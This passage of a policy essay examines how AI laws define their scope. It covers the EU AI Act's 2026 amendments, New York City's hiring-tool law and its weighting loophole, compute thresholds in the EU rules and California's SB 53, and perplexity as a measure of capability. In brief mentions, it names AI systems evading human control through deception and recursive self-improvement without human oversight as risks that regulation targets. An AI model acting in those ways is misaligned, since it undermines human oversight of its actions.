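Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, accept that the Act's definition establishes what regulators have authority over, but argue that it does not specify what they should examine. They propose an "operational" definition that divides AI products into a decision model, data and an interface, and identifies nine issues within these. They chose components that persist as technology changes. This definition would help a regulator examine a given system, but it does not settle which systems the law should cover. Software that applies hand-written benefit rules also has these three components, so regulators could check it for the same nine issues without asking whether it is AI.

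Tomić and Štimac also warn that the Act may under-regulate systems outside the high-risk category, such as consumer products that rely on biased data. In the recitals of the 2026 amendments, lawmakers acknowledge that systems outside the high-risk rules can cause similar harm, and give the example of biased scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can keep some groups from accessing public services. The amendments allow providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data to find and correct such bias, but do not require them to look for it. This gap comes from the Act's list of high-risk uses, so dropping the term AI would not close it.

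### Are uses easy to define?

Schuett says that applications can be defined precisely and that defining them is "by no means a novel challenge for the law". Annex III of the Act is a good test of this view because it is a long list of applications that companies have to check their own products against.

The Commission has found high-risk classification difficult to explain. Its guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but it only published a draft for consultation that May. The draft has over 130 pages of examples, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

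Many examples are easy to classify, but some show that even a plain phrase can be hard to apply. Annex III includes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. Yet in one of the draft's examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. If a self-employed plumber's only income comes from her business, it is hard to see how assessing the business's creditworthiness differs from assessing hers.

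Software with many uses is hard to classify because classification depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If a company presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes such uses. This stops providers from easily evading the rules, but classification then requires judging how the product is presented as a whole.

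Schuett's rating of "yes" for precision should therefore be "debatable". Even so, "evaluates eligibility for public benefits" is much easier to apply than "infers how to generate outputs", because a benefits agency knows what its software is for but may need a court to decide whether its regression model counts as AI.

### The 2026 amendments

The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the high-risk category for products. According to its recitals, the old definition of "safety component" risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's risk-based approach justified. Schuett makes the same objection to over-inclusive definitions.

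Under the EU regulation's new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone would qualify, but software that learns which floor the lift should wait on normally would not. Lawmakers also took machinery out of the direct high-risk rules, as Lewis Silkin (2026) reports, and let the Commission set AI requirements under the separate machinery law.

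A new prohibition comes closer to Schuett's third suggestion, which is to add capabilities. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Whatever purpose the provider states, the ban also applies if a system's capabilities or design make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. According to Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2026.

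The amendments left Article 3(1) unchanged and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. An agency that decides on benefits with a neural network therefore has sixteen more months before the high-risk duties begin, while an agency that uses fixed rules still has no such duties.

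## Do risk-based criteria work in other laws and for general-purpose models?

Risk-based criteria work in other laws when a regulator can check them from outside. They work less well for general-purpose models, because nobody can list the uses in advance and developers often discover dangerous abilities only by testing. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the think tank Aspen Digital, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) trace almost all legal definitions of AI to four families, each of which relies on one or more of the properties Schuett describes.

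| Family | What the definition depends on | Schuett's property |
|---|---|---|
| US defense act (2018) | Learning from data, human-like tasks or rational action; also names neural networks and machine learning | Capabilities and technical approaches |
| OECD (2019) | Making predictions, recommendations or decisions | Capabilities |
| "Automated decision system" laws (from 2019) | Contributing to decisions about people, usually of listed kinds | Applications, with some capabilities |
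| General-purpose model laws (from the EU AI Act) | Performing many different tasks, often with a compute threshold | Capabilities |

The defense act and the OECD define AI by capabilities, but nobody chose those capabilities because they cause harm. Laws that borrow these definitions therefore need other terms to narrow their scope. Colorado's AI Act, for example, starts from a definition like the OECD's and adds "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions". Adams and colleagues observe that such added terms often determine who has duties. Schuett made a similar point about the EU's first draft.

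### Laws on automated decisions

The third family began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill. Its 2022 version covers any system whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Other terms in the bill limit its duties to larger companies and to critical decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. The bill would cover a spreadsheet that a large lender used to decide who gets a mortgage.

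According to Adams and colleagues, the OECD revised its definition to cover generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, while the bill's decision-based wording needed no update. This supports Schuett's advice to define what people use a system for. But Congress has never passed the bill, so no company or court has had to apply it. According to the handbook's chapter on the 2022 version, "decision" is also undefined and may need to be reconsidered now that AI agents carry out whole tasks for people.

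New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers hiring tools, is a better test because employers have had to comply with it since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If the tool advances 42% of Black men and 52% of white men, the "impact ratio" for Black men is 42 ÷ 52, or about 0.81.

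The law has a multi-element definition. The tool must come from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and must produce a simplified output such as a score or recommendation. The employer must use it for hiring or promotion, and it must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules say that this last condition applies only if the employer does one of three things:

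- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer can satisfy or avoid the weighting test without changing how it hires. Suppose it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 30%. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and references into one "human assessment" worth 60%, every candidate still gets the same total, but the score no longer has the most weight and the tool falls outside the law.

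The rules also cover language models only partly. A model that ranks applicants would probably be covered, although the city passed the law before ChatGPT existed. A model that only summarizes each CV, without scoring or recommending anyone, probably would not be, even if the summary leads a manager to reject someone. Wording based on decisions may therefore apply to a new technology but miss new ways of influencing those decisions.

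### What happened in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check of the law, in which 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might have no such tool or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but cannot identify those that do not.

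Employers also had a reason to interpret the scope narrowly. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators usually suspect discrimination. Most tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published their audits.

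A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller also called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the bias audits published by 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

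The low number of published audits could therefore come from poor enforcement as much as from the scope clause. But the clause makes enforcement harder, because an official has to find out how much weight a manager gave a score. Interviews and demonstrations of the tools might show this, and the city has agreed to use them where appropriate.

Schuett rates capabilities as precise and practicable, but his definition of automated decision-making rules out any human involvement, so a manager who clicks "approve" on every ranking could take a tool out of scope. California's privacy regulator tried to prevent this in rules it completed in September 2025, which count human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An inspector still has to establish what the reviewer did.

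New York could drop the weighting test and cover every tool whose score the decision-maker receives. Some employers would then pay for audits of tools that hardly influence their decisions. That cost seems reasonable, because it is much easier to check whether an employer uses a tool than how much a manager trusts it.

### When no single use marks the risk

A law on hiring can base its scope on that use. Use doesn't identify the risk of a general-purpose model in the same way, because the same model might help one person write a cover letter and another write malware.

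In 2021, Schuett asked whether his approach would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He expected the technique used to build AGI to influence its risks, but he advised against relying on technique alone because researchers disagreed about whether existing techniques could produce AGI. Defining scope by application works poorly for a general system, though a law could still distinguish systems that answer questions from systems that carry out commands. The most important capability is generality, and he doubted that anyone could define it precisely enough.

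His solution is to define capabilities that could lead to AGI. He gives one example, recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

This definition does not meet Schuett's own requirements. A spam filter that retrains every night on user-reported messages iteratively improves its own performance. It might fall outside the definition if it is not an "agent", but Schuett does not define that word. A program that learns chess by playing against itself is an agent on any usual reading, and game-playing agents are his standard example of systems that need no regulation. The definition may also leave out the most worrying case, an AI system that designs a more capable successor, because that system improves another system's performance rather than "its own".

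A better definition might be "the ability to carry out, without human direction, most of the research needed to build a more capable AI system". This covers a system that designs its successor and excludes a spam filter, though lawyers could argue about "most" and "more capable". The risk is now a practical concern for developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

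Schuett later helped write *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which follows his procedure of starting from the risk. It targets highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, also from 2023, was more specific about the capabilities. It covered large models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing serious security risks. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

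These definitions are close to the source of the harm, but a developer may not know whether its model meets them until it has trained and tested the model. If the law itself requires the tests, a developer that skips them can say it had no reason to think the law applied.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers have dealt with this partly by using compute thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training starts, and early research found that models trained with more computation tended to be more capable. A common estimate for language models is:

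training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25, operations.

| Rule | Training operations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Over 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
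| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | The Act presumes systemic risk and adds duties such as adversarial testing and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Proposed US reporting rules under Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer would report to the Commerce Department |

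New York's RAISE Act also uses the term "frontier model".

By Schuett's requirements, a compute threshold is precise and practicable, but it is not directly connected to harm. Adams and colleagues report several objections from researchers. Developers can improve a model with better data or design without using more computation, and some may deliberately stay just under the threshold. Bias and misinformation also occur in models of every size. SB 53 may miss smaller models that developers "distil" from larger ones by training them on the larger ones' outputs, and it may not count the computation a model uses to reason after release.

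Strong evidence now supports the objection about efficiency. Kaplan states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the same on social media and added that people often overestimate the figure. backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish's figure includes the training that follows the initial run. SB 53 counts that training too, so these models still fall below its threshold.

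Anthropic may still be covered. SB 53 places most of its duties on developers, and a company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" regardless of how much compute its other models used. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more. If that inference is right, Anthropic has company-wide duties under SB 53, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its models below the 10^26 threshold. A competitor whose models were all below the threshold would have neither kind of duty, even if they were just as capable.

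The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it works better for now. But any fixed threshold will miss more models of a given capability as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for that capability halves every year. A model that needs 1.6 × 10^26 operations today would need 0.8 × 10^26 next year, which is below California's threshold, and it would fall below the EU's after four years. Lowering the threshold would cover such models again, but it would also cover older, weaker ones that used as much computation less efficiently. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the legislature has to act on the recommendations.

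机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the concern is AI that speeds up AI research, the harm would begin with a developer's internal use, at least some of which would fall outside the definition. SB 53's definition depends on training, so it does not have this gap.

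### Would perplexity be a better measure?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure of what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his case for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. (Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.)

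Pachocki suggests that developers commit not to pass shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would be voluntary, but a law could also use loss to define its scope. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold would reflect improvements in data or design that make a model better at predicting text.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes the model capable.

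The objection about reinforcement learning seems to rule out using perplexity alone, because two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. SB 53's threshold does count the computation spent on reinforcement learning. A law could cover models that either exceed a compute threshold or fall below a perplexity limit, which would miss fewer capable models but include more harmless ones. It would also need a standard test text, since developers' perplexity figures are comparable only if they are measured on the same text.

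### Regulating conduct or companies instead

A law can avoid some of these problems by not defining the technology at all. In the closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia argues that discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy existed before AI, and that a law can often prohibit them directly. He warns that naming a technology can also favour it. Early US telecommunications law assumed telephone circuits, which later made data networks hard to classify. Casey and Lemley take a similar view of self-driving cars in a passage that Schuett quotes: "What we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior."

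Technology-neutral rules work well when people can see the conduct, such as a car running a red light. A rejected job applicant cannot see whether software scored women lower than men. US law already prohibited discriminatory hiring when New York wrote Local Law 144, but *Null Compliance* points out that federal regulators would not normally see the information that the city's audits reveal. A technology-neutral version of the law could require employers to publish selection rates for every hiring process, including those run entirely by people. Employers could no longer avoid an audit by reclassifying a tool, and applicants could compare software with human reviewers, whose bias no law requires employers to disclose. The drawback is that every employer, even a restaurant hiring two waiters, would have to collect and publish the data.

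Conduct rules are even weaker against rare catastrophes. A law could prohibit releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, but punishing the developer after an attack would be too late. Preventing an attack requires testing models before release, so lawmakers have to specify which developers must run the tests.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that lawmakers regulate the largest AI developers as entities, instead of attaching duties to particular models or uses. SB 53 partly does this by adding duties for "large" frontier developers, which it identifies by annual revenue, but a company must still train a model using more than 10^26 operations to qualify. Without that condition, Kaplan's disclosure would not affect coverage, because a large developer would have the same duties however efficiently it trained its models. The duties could also extend to models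 it used only internally. Revenue and research spending are also easier to audit than capabilities.

The main weakness of entity-based regulation is that a company's size does not cause the harm. A small company could distil a dangerous model from a larger one and have no duties, while a large developer would have to assess harmless products unless the law exempted them. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can modify and run the model, and rules for the original company do not apply to those who do. This approach also changes the question from what a law covers to whom it covers. Schuett left that question aside, saying that it "deserves a paper on its own".
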